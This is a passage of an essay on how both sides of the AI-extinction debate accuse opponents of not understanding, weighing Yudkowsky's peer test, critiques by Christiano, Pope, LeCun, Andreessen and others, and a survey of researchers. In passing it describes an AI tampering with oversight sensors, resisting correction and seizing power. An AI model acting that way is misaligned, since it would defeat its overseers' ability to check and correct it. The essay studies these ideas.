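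It seems undetermined whether the two people are peers. Each can keep a belief that the rest of the evidence supports. Christensen suggests that people have some default entitlement to trust their own thinking, which weak independent evidence about a dissenter isn't enough to overturn. But someone with only such evidence doesn't know how much weight the dissenter's opinion deserves, so she can't say that he doesn't understand the problem, or leave him out when she counts how many informed people agree with her.

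She may also have less reason to be confident to begin with. Vavova points out that on hard moral questions the evidence is often so unclear that a humble person would be close to agnostic even before hearing that anyone disagreed. The same is true of the probability of extinction from AI, which even Hinton says nobody knows how to estimate reliably. Someone who is 95% sure in either direction has to get that confidence from the arguments, because having little in common with her opponents doesn't justify it.

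The dissenter's arguments still need an answer. In *Persistent disagreement*, the philosopher Catherine Elgin imagines two palaeontologists, Jack and Jill, and warns that if Jack can easily dismiss Jill's opinion, her disagreement gives him no reason to re-examine his own. If Jack admits that he can't tell which of them is the better judge, he at least has a reason to find out why she disagrees.

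## How the concerned side uses the argument

*AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a list of 43 points about why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, is likely to kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, published it in June 2022. Most of the list is about the danger, but points 38 to 41 are about the people who work on it. Near the end, he proposes a test for being his equal in AI safety that hardly anyone could pass, including most people who agree with him.

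In point 38 Yudkowsky argues that the field of AI safety is making no real progress and couldn't recognise it if it did, because nearly everyone in it picks problems on which they can appear to succeed. In point 39 he says he worked out the dangers without anyone persuading him, and has little hope of getting good work from people who waited for somebody else's argument. He adds in point 40 that hiring geniuses from other fields won't help much either, because they "probably do not know where the real difficulties are". In point 41 he says that reading the list can't make anyone a core researcher, because that takes the ability to write it from scratch without prompting, which "is what makes somebody a peer of its author".

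### An ability that only believers can show

Yudkowsky is demanding more than agreement, since a reader who accepts all 43 points still fails the test. Most of the people he criticises in this passage are on his own side. He is also asking who can do the research, and someone who can't may still have a sound opinion about the danger. He writes that "It's guaranteed that some of my analysis is mistaken", and that a peer could find and fix the mistakes. He concedes that very talented people who have done their reading are more likely to contribute than a random person.

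Point 40 contains a good argument, which is that success in a field where people quickly find out whether their work is any good may not carry over to a field where they don't. The same doubt applies to superforecasters who judge the risk of extinction, and it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about AI.

Agreeing with Yudkowsky is necessary to pass his test, though not sufficient. Suppose an engineer spends five years looking for ways AGI could kill everyone and finds what she considers a good answer to each. She could perhaps write his list if asked, but she would never write it spontaneously, because she doesn't believe it. She would therefore fail the test even if she is right about AGI.

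Suppose five of the 100 specialists could have written the list unprompted. All five must accept that AI poses a serious risk, so their agreement is no more informative than the agreement of all 60 was.

Point 39 has a similar problem. Yudkowsky describes the missing skill as the ability to "notice lethal difficulties", but a researcher who doesn't think a difficulty is lethal has missed something only if it is lethal.

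Whether the test is circular depends on how someone uses it. A man convinced that a dam is about to burst might hire only engineers who spotted the cracks for themselves. He assumes the cracks are there, but he doesn't cite his hiring as evidence for them. Yudkowsky can choose colleagues this way without arguing in a circle, though it may be a poor way to choose. A mathematics graduate student moving into AI safety pointed out that nobody expects climate researchers to have discovered climate change independently.

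Using the test to discount someone's opinion about whether AI is dangerous would be circular. If the engineer reports that she found no lethal difficulties, and a critic replies that she can't be a peer because she didn't write the list, his only evidence against her is her answer. Yudkowsky doesn't make the critic's argument in points 38 to 41, but some of his readers could easily take it from them.

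Yudkowsky comes closer in his preamble, which deals with instrumental convergence and "orthogonality", the thesis that an AI could combine almost any goal with any level of intelligence. He says readers who don't know what these are, or "don't see for yourself why they're true", need a different introduction. An author may state his assumptions, but a philosopher who has studied the arguments for orthogonality and rejects them doesn't need an introduction to it. Yudkowsky also remarks that the major funders in effective altruism, a movement that pays for much AI safety work, no longer seem "visibly in denial" about the two theses. The remark is circular because it treats rejecting the theses as refusing to face facts and gives no other ground for saying so, but it is an aside, and he doesn't use it as evidence for either thesis.

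### Why nobody else had written the list

Yudkowsky also draws a conclusion about the world from his test. Nobody else wrote such a list during the roughly five years he was busy with other things. He infers that humanity has only one person who can, and adds, "That's not what surviving worlds look like." The inference works only if people who were able to write the list would probably have done so, but it isn't circular.

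Paul Christiano disputed this the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He starts with 19 points of agreement, including that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He also agrees that many safety projects don't address the key difficulties. But he thinks Yudkowsky's list is mostly rhetoric or teaching, which other researchers had no particular reason to prioritize. In his view, it collects points that people had made before, and its emphasis reflects Yudkowsky's own interests.

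Christiano adds that researchers had made more careful arguments elsewhere, such as in a report by his organisation, the Alignment Research Center, on how to get an AI to tell people what it knows. The report discusses, for example, how an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so that everything looks fine. He counts at least ten difficulties in the report as serious as the 20 or so technical ones in Yudkowsky's list, with about half of them also appearing in that list.

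In *On AGI Ruin*, Zvi Mowshowitz goes through Yudkowsky's list point by point and mostly agrees with it, but he concludes that other people's silence doesn't show whether they had the necessary understanding. He notes that few people in AI safety write as well as Yudkowsky, and that anyone else who published a list with that much ranting and contempt could expect a bad reception. They would feel obliged to write something longer and more careful, which would take much more time.

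A rough calculation supports him. Suppose ten people could have written the list, and each had a 5% chance of doing so in those five years. The chance that none of them would is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so we would expect nobody to have written it. If each had a 50% chance, the chance that none of them would is about one in a thousand, and Yudkowsky could fairly conclude that there weren't ten such people.

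The graduate student had privately written a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky that overlapped a good deal with Christiano's. He said he hadn't published it mainly because of the effort, but also because he feared people would treat it as the ramblings of "a self-impressed newcomer". Yudkowsky was dismayed and said that people with objections should speak up. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky's condescension was part of the reason they didn't.

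Mowshowitz also doubts the skill in point 39 is as mysterious as Yudkowsky makes it sound. He says he once had no "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail, and learned some of it from Yudkowsky's examples. If people can learn the skill, a researcher who needed someone else's argument at first could still become a good one.

### Who marks the test?

The most popular comment on *AGI Ruin* claimed that many other people could have written it, so readers asked Yudkowsky to test that claim. He reluctantly did so in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Yudkowsky was writing about 2,000 words on its principles for an online novel, and he invited readers to write a better version before he published his.

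Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't really believe in tests like the one in point 41, and that he would fail many tests that other people designed around things they found easy. This is a large concession, because the test in point 41 was built around something he had found possible and other people hadn't tried.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote a list of 15 corrigibility principles in about 40 minutes, and one reader called it the best so far. Kulveit saw no point in polishing it, but someone else later expanded it into *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*. Christiano declined to write a competing list because he thought listing principles was the wrong way to approach corrigibility, and he predicted that the result would come down to "a question of taste". He felt the same about the claim that nobody else could have written *AGI Ruin*.

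The researcher Evan Hubinger matched the core technical ideas in *AGI Ruin* to earlier work by himself, Christiano, Richard Ngo and Scott Garrabrant. Other readers disputed some of the matches. Yudkowsky then invited him to name difficulties that *AGI Ruin* had left out, and Hubinger named five. One was that nobody can verify that a model is safe without seeing how its developers trained it. Yudkowsky answered that he had been trying to list more central difficulties, though he thought many people would benefit from a list of a hundred less central ones.

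Yudkowsky may have been right that the difficulties he listed were more central. But judging which difficulties are central requires a view of how AI will develop and what is likely to go wrong, and these researchers disagree about that. A marker who shares Yudkowsky's view will give high marks to people who share it too. The test therefore works badly even among people who all think AI is dangerous. Appointing another marker is also hard, because Yudkowsky says in point 40 that funders can't tell good work from bad without him standing over their shoulders. That would make AI safety a cognitive island, with him the only person able to recognise good work.

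Christiano doubts that Yudkowsky understands other people well enough to pass an ideological Turing test, in which a person must state an opposing view so well that its supporters think he shares it. Yudkowsky could pass the test without becoming more optimistic, so the criticism isn't circular. But Christiano hadn't given him the test, and the criticism is only a guess until someone does.

Christiano's more specific criticisms are easier to check. He says Yudkowsky alternates between claiming that people must get a dangerous AI right on the first critical try and claiming that they can't learn anything useful from failures before then. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second, since researchers can study weaker systems. He also says Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that physicists would be mistaken about the Higgs boson, and expected AI to come from a small group rather than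 a large industry. The 2023 *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* treats all this as part of a broader debate within the AI safety community. Both men belong to the concerned side, and neither could plausibly say the other hasn't thought about the problem.

### Ngo asks for predictions

Yudkowsky had faced a related challenge in 2021, in a series of written conversations with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. Part of his case that AI is dangerous rests on expected utility theory. An agent that is good at getting what it wants will weigh possible outcomes by how much it wants them and how likely they are, and choose accordingly. Yudkowsky thinks any sufficiently capable AI will work roughly like this, whatever its designers intended. Ngo asked what successful predictions the theory had made.

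Yudkowsky said that to understand utility as he did, Ngo would have to do "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". One might be to work out, a few dozen times, how to drain money from an agent whose choices break the rules of utility theory. He also complained that the typical effective altruist had never found a simple pattern and seen it hold in unexpected places.

Exercises like these would be a fair test, because a person could do them all and still doubt that they tell us much about AI. But since Yudkowsky couldn't say what the full set was, Ngo couldn't show that he had completed it. If Ngo had done three dozen and remained unconvinced, Yudkowsky could have said that he needed to do more. It is unclear whether the charge is circular, because that depends on what Yudkowsky would have said.

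Yudkowsky gave reasons for the lack of striking predictions from expected utility theory. Evolutionary theory predicts that people will enjoy sex, he said, but nobody is impressed because everyone already knew that. Similarly, expected utility theory predicts that if a regulation stops someone making money, he will look for a way round it. Ngo replied that people have often been misled by theories that fitted the existing data beautifully. He thought a theory that made such strong claims about things nobody could yet check should also shed light on something people could check.

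When Shah and Yudkowsky later discussed the exchange, Yudkowsky argued that Ngo was asking for the wrong kind of evidence. Newton's theory of gravity led astronomers to Neptune, he said, but nobody faults probability theory for never having led anyone to a planet. This is a reasonable point about mathematics, but Ngo was asking whether Yudkowsky was applying the mathematics correctly to machines that don't exist yet, and a proof can't settle that.

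John Wentworth, who shared Yudkowsky's frustration, showed in a comment that the request wasn't hopeless. Bacteria can often turn one nutrient into another and back again, which uses energy. He predicted from the theory that they will shut down one of the two processes whenever running both would waste energy. He said that finding a bacterium that ran both for no discoverable purpose would be strong evidence against the theory. The prediction is only distantly related to human extinction, but a sceptic could check it.

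In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Yudkowsky said that Dario Amodei had made something like an advance prediction of what it could do, and that this was some evidence for Amodei's view of AI. Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky had made any advance predictions of his own between about 2008 and 2015.

To settle such arguments, Christiano offers to make predictions that compete with Yudkowsky's. He argues that if Yudkowsky's intuitions come from 20 years of evidence, they should help him predict things better than people who lack them. If they come from reasoning, Yudkowsky should be able to explain that reasoning. Two mathematicians who disagree about a theorem can try to prove it instead of arguing about whose instinct is deeper.

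Ngo thought he understood the idea well enough to invent an analogy for it about as good as one of Nate Soares's. But he didn't know whether Yudkowsky found the idea more convincing because Yudkowsky understood the details better, or because the two of them had different instincts about how far to trust abstract ideas. Someone who treats disagreement as proof of not understanding rules out the second possibility without checking. The problem may also be in the explanation. A reader of one of Soares's essays said he had talked with Soares for over 100 hours in a year and still didn't have a satisfying picture of the arguments.

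### Inexperience and a real misunderstanding

In a 2023 podcast interview, Yudkowsky said that optimists hadn't yet run into the real problems of making AI safe, and that doing so would turn them into "grizzled old cynics". Quintin Pope, a researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, found it patronising to suggest that he was optimistic only because he was inexperienced, but he admitted that the suggestion could still be right.

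Pope also thought it was wrong because experienced machine learning theorists used to explain why very large neural networks would memorise their training examples and fail at anything new, and then the networks worked. Yudkowsky had also misjudged how hard some research was. He assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method of training AI to produce images, hadn't worked on the first attempt, but according to their inventor they worked within a day. This criticism is fair because Pope names the claim and anyone can look it up, though one mistake like this doesn't show that Yudkowsky is a bad judge of AI risk.

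Yudkowsky also said in the interview that he must be wrong about something, but that this gave little reason for hope. He compared himself to someone building their first rocket, who would be surprised if a mistake made it fly twice as high on half the fuel. Pope replied that Yudkowsky is listing reasons the rocket will fail, not building it, so if one of those reasons is wrong, the rocket's chances improve.

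Pope seems to be right about this. Someone with a long list of reasons for pessimism should expect to become less pessimistic, on average, when he finds that one of them is mistaken. A particular mistake could still make things look worse, for instance if Yudkowsky had underestimated how fast AI would improve. In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky says only that his mistakes are not "necessarily in a hopeful direction", which is more defensible. It also makes his admission less generous than it first appears, because he can admit to being wrong somewhere without conceding anything to optimists.

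The same exchange includes a good example of a fair charge of misunderstanding. Yudkowsky had said that today's AI doesn't get smarter as you run it, and Pope objected that models get smarter throughout their training. Yudkowsky answered that Pope had completely misunderstood him, because he meant that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time somebody uses it. Pope accepted the correction and rewrote that part of his essay. He then argued that the corrected claim didn't support Yudkowsky's conclusion either, since developers can already build systems that learn while in use and mostly choose not to.

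Yudkowsky was right that Pope had misunderstood a sentence, and Pope could correct that mistake and still disagree. If Yudkowsky had told him only that he didn't understand AI risk, Pope wouldn't have known what to correct.

### Statements since 2025

By the time of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares were giving readers very different advice. In their online supplement, *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, they say that readers can mostly judge the quality of the arguments directly, and that any explanation of why people still disagree should be "an afterthought". This advice avoids circular dismissal, because a reader can follow it and still side with LeCun.

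Later on the same page, however, Yudkowsky and Soares say that many eminent scientists are gravely worried while others dismiss the concerns "without articulating much in the way of counterargument". They ask readers to imagine physicists who could grow nuclear bombs without understanding how the bombs worked. They wrote both sides of the imagined conversation and gave all the arguments to the worried side. Two-thirds of the most decorated physicists warn of deadly radiation and ask people to look at their arguments. The rest reply that this sounds ridiculous and that somebody is always predicting doom.

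The complaint about missing counterarguments isn't circular, since a scientist could supply a detailed counterargument and still disagree. It would become circular if those making it counted an objection as a counterargument only when it persuaded them. The complaint may be fair to some of its targets, but the sentence containing it doesn't identify them, so a reader can't check. It would be unfair to Pope, whose reply to Yudkowsky runs to many pages.

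*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, published in autumn 2025, contains a similar mixture. It explains why people at MIRI are so confident that the problem is hard. One of its arguments is that an AI would have a reason to resist correction, because most goals are easier to achieve if nobody changes them. You would likewise refuse a pill that made you enjoy murder, even though you would be happy about it afterwards, because you don't want to become a murderer. The post traces MIRI's confidence to technical intuitions its researchers built up over years of work, and allows that it makes sense for a reader not to be convinced, which leaves room for informed dissent. But it also says that nobody has really responded to the arguments. Whether that charge is fair or circular depends on what would count as really responding, which is unclear.

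Hinton's remark in September 2026, that an estimate of 1% is foolish, is unclear in another way. He didn't say that people who give that estimate fail to understand AI, but he would need a good reason to rule it out as confidently as Ana could rule out $450. Yampolskiy's older complaint, that many commentators don't know the literature on AI risk, is a fair kind of complaint, because anyone could check what a particular commentator has read. Mowshowitz is harsher in his commentary, where he says it is frustrating to watch people "choose not to understand, or pretend not to understand", or occasionally really not understand, how strongly an AI would tend to resist correction. He doesn't mention the possibility that some of them understand and disagree. Yet a few lines later he says that he finds the problem somewhat less hopeless than Yudkowsky does.

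The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about a central argument of their book. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, which he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, he considers AI systems that are smarter than people and have alien drives. He is more optimistic than they are that such systems might turn down chances to seize power, though he shares their alarm at the idea of having to try it. He thanks Soares for discussing the issues with him at length, so it would be hard to say that he disagrees because nobody has explained the argument to him.

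## How the sceptical side uses the argument

Sceptics have long explained fear of AI as a misunderstanding of the technology. In November 2014 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, an essay that Robohub republished. He told people who feared malevolent AI to relax, and blamed the recent alarm on "fundamental misunderstandings" of how AI was progressing. He said much of the alarm came from prominent people "who are in tech but not AI".

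### Cats, lizards and a forecast

Brooks explained that engineers could at the time use deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to teach a machine to recognise a picture of a cat, or to tell from a temperature sensor that part of a jet engine was about to fail. But the machine wouldn't know that a cat is more like a dog than a salamander, and it wouldn't have goals. A Roomba circles a dirty patch until it's clean, but it treats a person as just another obstacle and doesn't know that houses exist.

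Brooks argued that a malevolent machine would need intentions and a deep understanding of people, and that faster computers wouldn't provide either. As an example, he noted that winged aircraft had existed for more than a century before researchers got one to land on a branch, and that this took new mathematics as well as more computing power. He thought AI might, with spectacular luck, have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years, but that malevolent AI would take "most likely, centuries".

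Brooks accused people of mistaking progress in recognising patterns for progress towards machines with intentions. Some people probably did make that mistake in 2014. The charge isn't circular, because someone could accept everything he said about cats and Roombas and still fear what engineers might build by 2040. But he used it to explain the alarm as a whole, without looking at what any particular alarmed person believed. He also assumed that alarmed people feared a deliberately evil machine, whereas the system in Hinton's carbon dioxide example isn't malicious.

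The essay also cites a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala for Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. They looked at 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions were no different from other people's, and the predictions tended strongly to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. This is a good reason to distrust someone who said in 2014 that human-level AI was 20 years away, but also someone who said it was centuries away. And if experts had no advantage on this question, it mattered less that the people raising the alarm weren't experts.

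Brooks's 30 years end in 2044, but his forecast already looks badly wrong. AI systems now prove new theorems and write software, which is far beyond a lizard's abilities. Brooks said that deep learning didn't help a machine explain what it knew or work out what would follow if that knowledge were false. Language models now do both routinely, though not always reliably. Progress has been far faster than he expected, though he could reply that these systems still have no real intentions.

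The forecast failed even though his description of the deep learning of 2014 was largely accurate, so a person can know current systems very well and still misjudge future ones. LeCun admitted in 2023, in the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, that the performance of language models had surprised people in the field, including him.

### What LeCun argues, and what he says about the people who disagree

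LeCun has given several reasons for not worrying that don't depend on what he thinks of his opponents. At a press event in Paris in June 2023, he called the fear of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He told TIME that the desire to dominate evolved in social species with hierarchies. Orangutans are clever but not social, he said, and they don't want to dominate anyone. He added that the people who want to be leaders are mostly not the cleverest.

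LeCun's point about orangutans and human leaders is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence automatically brings a lust for power. It doesn't answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on any desire to dominate, so someone worried about AI risk could agree with him and remain just as worried.

LeCun also said in Paris that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". For this to work, developers have to notice the danger in time and then stop. By his own account of the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI failed to notice. As for stopping, Marcus thinks many people at the leading companies have found justifications for continuing to work on a technology they believe is dangerous, which he finds terrifying.

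LeCun's favourite comparison is with the turbojet. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make one safe, because nobody had invented it, but engineers later made it extremely reliable. TIME added an editor's note that thousands of passengers died along the way. In remarks reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun accepts that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aircraft have, but says it won't wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky and Christiano dispute that last claim when they warn about the first critical try. LeCun also calls it premature to say that the problem is unsolvable before anyone has a credible design, but confidence that it is solvable seems equally premature.

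Speaking to TIME about the many people who say AI isn't safe, he said, "But they are naive. They have no idea." He had just pointed out that anyone can imagine ways for a turbojet to fail, while designing a reliable one takes real expertise. If he meant that most worried people have never designed an AI system, he was right, and that is easy to check. But the only thing he said about these people was that they say AI isn't safe, so the remark as it stands is circular. He went on to say that researchers haven't even begun to solve the problem because they have no good design for a superintelligent system, which would mean that nobody has much idea, including people who aren't worried.

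Some of LeCun's other charges are fairer. In 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal*, as TechSpot reports, that people wrongly assume anything that can use language must be smart. This is a real, specific error and may well explain why some users overestimate chatbots, but it doesn't apply to someone who worries because AI agents broke into another company's computers. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, from May 2026, he points to a long history of AI researchers expecting human-level machines too soon. That is fair evidence about how well they judge dates, and he could use it whether or not they were worried.

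### Andreessen's "category error"

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", meaning a mistake about what kind of thing AI is. He argues that AI is mathematics, code and computers, which people build, own and control. Because it did not evolve to fight for survival, he says, it doesn't want anything and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

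If he is right, anyone who fears AI has misunderstood what it is, not merely exaggerated the danger. But his argument also depends on the premise that only living things can have goals. That may be true of goals that someone feels strongly about, but it isn't true of the kind that matters here, since nobody has to believe that a chess program is alive to expect it to protect its king. An engineer could agree that the system in Hinton's example was nothing but mathematics and code, and still fear it.

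Andreessen names the error and explains why he thinks it is one, so the charge isn't circular. It is fair to anyone who imagines computers coming to life, as in films, but not to Hinton or most of the researchers who share his concern.

The literary scholar Alan Jacobs noticed an inconsistency while annotating Andreessen's essay. Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate" a few pages before he compares AI to a toaster. He presumably means that the tutor will behave as if it were patient and compassionate. But a machine could also behave as if it were hostile, and people would have to deal with that behaviour whether or not the hostility was real.

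Andreessen also asks what would falsify the claim that AI might kill everyone, and how people would know they were getting close to danger. These are fair questions, similar to the one Ngo asked Yudkowsky, and someone concerned about AI risk could answer them without changing their mind.

### Would knowing how language models work remove the worry?

Language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns from their training. Some sceptics suggest that nobody who understood this would be afraid of them. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna come close to saying so in *The AI Con* (2025). They want to teach the public how these systems work and to "dispel the notion that they are thinking machines". Bender and Hanna call "AI" a marketing term for several unrelated kinds of automation, and say that readers of fluent text find it hard not to imagine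 a mind behind it.

Their historical example is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what users said into questions. Computer scientists hailed it as proof that machines could replace human labour, and Weizenbaum was so shocked that he spent the rest of his life criticising AI.

In the opening chapter of *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna mostly attribute talk of extinction to money and power, not ignorance. They argue that such talk makes the technology look mighty and draws attention away from people it is already hurting. They also say that estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, are "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact". This criticism is fair, and Hinton also distrusts the numbers, but it applies to low estimates as well. Participants at a Senate forum that Bender and Hanna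 describe gave estimates from 0 to 90%, and the lowest estimate had no better data behind it than the highest.

A later chapter of *The AI Con*, quoted in a hostile review titled *"The AI Con" Con*, calls ChatGPT "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete". Even if that is correct, developers can still connect a program that only continues text to a computer that carries out whatever commands the program writes, and the commands will work whether or not the program understands them.

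The book's own examples also show that a system can do harm without thinking. Police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched his driving licence to footage of a thief. The Israeli army used another system to expand its list of targets in Gaza. Someone who learned from Bender and Hanna that AI understands nothing might reasonably become more worried about putting it in charge of things.

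Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, has accepted the sceptics' account of how they work and still thought that the stakes were high. In a television interview, Hinton said that AI systems understand and are intelligent. Marcus sharply disagreed on both points in his commentary, *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, but concluded that Hinton was "wrong about some of the science, but right about what's at stake".

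Brooks's later writing makes one fair charge and one unclear one. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that when people see a machine perform a task, they credit it with the general competence of a person who could do the same, and that they overlook the people behind the scenes. For example, one online retailer ran shops without checkouts, where remote workers spent an hour or more per customer watching videos to see what was in the basket. Anyone who based their opinion of AI on those shops had made a mistake that somebody could point out.

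But Brooks also writes that "LLMs cannot reason at all", and that "otherwise smart people are desperate to claim that they can". His reason is that the models aren't doing what people do when they reason. That may be true, depending on what he counts as reasoning, but it doesn't show that the models are harmless. He notes in the same post that chess programs can beat any human player, and they do so largely by brute force. He would reply that chess is a closed world without surprises, unlike a road or a battlefield. That is a better argument because it is about what machines can do rather than whether to call it reasoning.

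Sceptics can misunderstand their opponents too. According to *"The AI Con" Con*, Bender and Hanna summarise the doom scenario as one in which machines become "sentient" enough to have interests of their own. The reviewer objects that people who fear AI have often said it wouldn't have to be conscious to be dangerous. It is fair to point out this specific error, but Bender and Hanna could correct it and still think the scenario is a fantasy.

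### Explaining Hinton and Bengio

For years sceptics discounted the best-known people who warned about AI on the grounds that they did not work in the field. In an interview quoted in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), Brooks said of Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees that "they don't work in AI themselves". He added that people who work in AI know how hard it is to turn anything into a working product. In a 2018 lecture at the University of Oxford, he made the same point about a professor of physics at MIT who had also raised the alarm. In *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) likewise remarked that none of the prominent public figures issuing warnings were "actual AI experts".

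Working in AI is an answer-neutral criterion, meaning that a person can meet it whichever answer they give. It was a fair reason to give Hawking's opinion less weight than an AI researcher's, though not to ignore his arguments. Someone who met it could also come to worry about AI, and in 2023 two of the most eminent researchers did. Hinton left Google that May so that he could speak openly about the danger, and Bengio published an essay on how "rogue AIs" might arise. jai, who wrote the script for a video about the dispute, reports that LeCun was still saying that the people terrified of AI were rarely the people who built it. In the script, jai answers him by pointing to Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the three leading AI companies.

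Sceptics couldn't plausibly say that Hinton didn't know how neural networks worked, so they needed another explanation for his disagreement with them. LeCun's best one was that Hinton "believes LLMs are smarter than I believe they are", as he told TIME, and so expects human-level AI sooner. This doesn't accuse Hinton of ignorance. According to WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton thinks that neural networks understand and reason as people do. The two men know the same facts about how engineers train the models but disagree about what those facts imply.

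In the same interview LeCun also said that Hinton and Bengio "cannot imagine how to make those systems safe", whereas he had thought about it for years. He proposed building objectives into a system so that it could not produce an output that broke them, and said that writing them would be "somewhat similar to designing laws for people". This accuses Hinton and Bengio of lacking imagination rather than knowledge. LeCun had some evidence for it, because Hinton had publicly doubted that anyone could solve the problem. But Hinton could have that doubt and still understand LeCun's design, if he expected a clever system to find loopholes in it as clever people do in laws. The charge is circular if LeCun would not accept that Hinton had imagined the design and rejected it.

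Andreessen concedes that some of the people he calls true believers are "actual innovators of the technology", and his essay links to a news report about Hinton's resignation. These innovators know that AI is mathematics and code, so he questions their motives instead of their understanding. He cites John von Neumann's jibe about Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. He says readers should watch what the innovators do, not what they say, but Hinton had just given up his job. Andreessen admits that impugning motives isn't sufficient and goes on to give arguments. Hinton's motives, however, have no bearing on whether he is right.

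LeCun has also increasingly talked about his opponents' psychology. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* quotes him calling the doomsayers "apocalyptic cults". In October 2026 he told Forlini that people working in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and that effective altruists inside AI companies make bad decisions out of "paranoia". He called Amodei deluded while complaining about Amodei's ties to the movement. These remarks are closer to Bulverism than to circular dismissal. LeCun would have to show that Amodei's view is wrong before using psychology to explain why he believes it.

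Marcus sets a different standard. He accepts that people at OpenAI and Anthropic have technical expertise, but sees less reason to think they have "broad expertise about how the world works". He says people who predict extinction know "not the slightest thing about how war works", though they are in effect predicting a war between humans and machines. It is reasonable to ask whether they understand war, and a general who was worried about AI could meet that standard. Marcus also argues that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how they could kill every human being. But he says he has never seen anyone from that world address the question "with nuance and sophistication", and it is unclear what would satisfy him. Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that their critics offer little counterargument has the same weakness.

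Jordan's objection that Hinton never built a company with real products is accurate but beside the point. Bender and Hanna describe the company that Hinton and two of his students auctioned in 2012. It had no product, and its website showed only its name. All it really had was a paper showing that their method worked. Google paid $44 million for the company, presumably because the three understood neural networks better than almost anyone else.

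These standards mostly come from different people, who are entitled to disagree about what counts as expertise. One person who dropped each standard as soon as Hinton met it would be committing the no true Scotsman fallacy. LeCun has used more than one, but he may have needed a new explanation because more people who build AI have voiced alarm since 2023. A reader who accepted every standard would find almost no worried person worth listening to. Hawking would be excluded because he didn't work in AI, Hinton because he had no product, Amodei because he has one to sell, and Amodei's staff because they don't know enough about war. Few sceptics would qualify either, since LeCun chairs an AI company and Andreessen invests in technology.

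### Theories of the future and knowledge of the present

The concerned side tends to say that its critics lack a theory of future systems, such as instrumental convergence. Sceptics more often say that worried people don't know how present systems work or how hard they are to build. Each side asks for the kind of knowledge its own members are most likely to have.

The sceptics' standard is easier to apply than Yudkowsky's, because anyone can look up whether a person works on neural networks, whereas only someone who shares Yudkowsky's alarm could pass his test for being a peer. The sceptics' standard is also easier to refute, which is why Hinton and Bengio, both neural network researchers, embarrassed the people who relied on it when they warned about AI risk.

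But knowledge of present systems is only loosely connected to the question. Brooks had it and still made a bad forecast about lizards, and Hinton and LeCun both have it and have reached opposite conclusions. The concerned side's theories are at least about the systems that might cause a catastrophe, though nobody has shown that people who have mastered these theories predict those systems any better. Each side also considers both present and future systems. LeCun has a design for future AI, and Hinton's concern grew partly out of his high opinion of existing models.

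People on both sides can make the same complaint and draw different conclusions from it. LeCun told Forlini that many AI companies lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity, a fair charge that outsiders can check. An OpenAI safety researcher had said much the same that week. LeCun concluded that the recent incidents were "totally preventable" and that he had no reason to worry, while the researcher thought this ignorance was one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world".

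## Whether measured understanding predicts opinion on AI risk

Some people who worry about AI risk think that anyone who understood AI better would worry too, while some sceptics think that better understanding would end the worry. Researchers can test both claims by measuring what people understand separately from what they believe. If either claim is right, people who know more should lean towards that side, and people who learn more should move towards it. Three studies have tried something like this, though none tested understanding with a proper exam.

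### How many experts know the arguments?

Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied, about one in ten. He first asked them how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. Later they rated their agreement with nine statements about AI.

Of the AI researchers surveyed, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. (The paper's abstract says that just 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Yampolskiy's complaint that commentators don't know the literature on AI risk therefore applies to many AI researchers too.

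Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23) or that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" (−0.30). These correlations mean that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the first opinion and 9% in the second. The correlation with saying that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks was only 0.09, which could easily be chance. Overall, 77% of respondents agreed with that statement.

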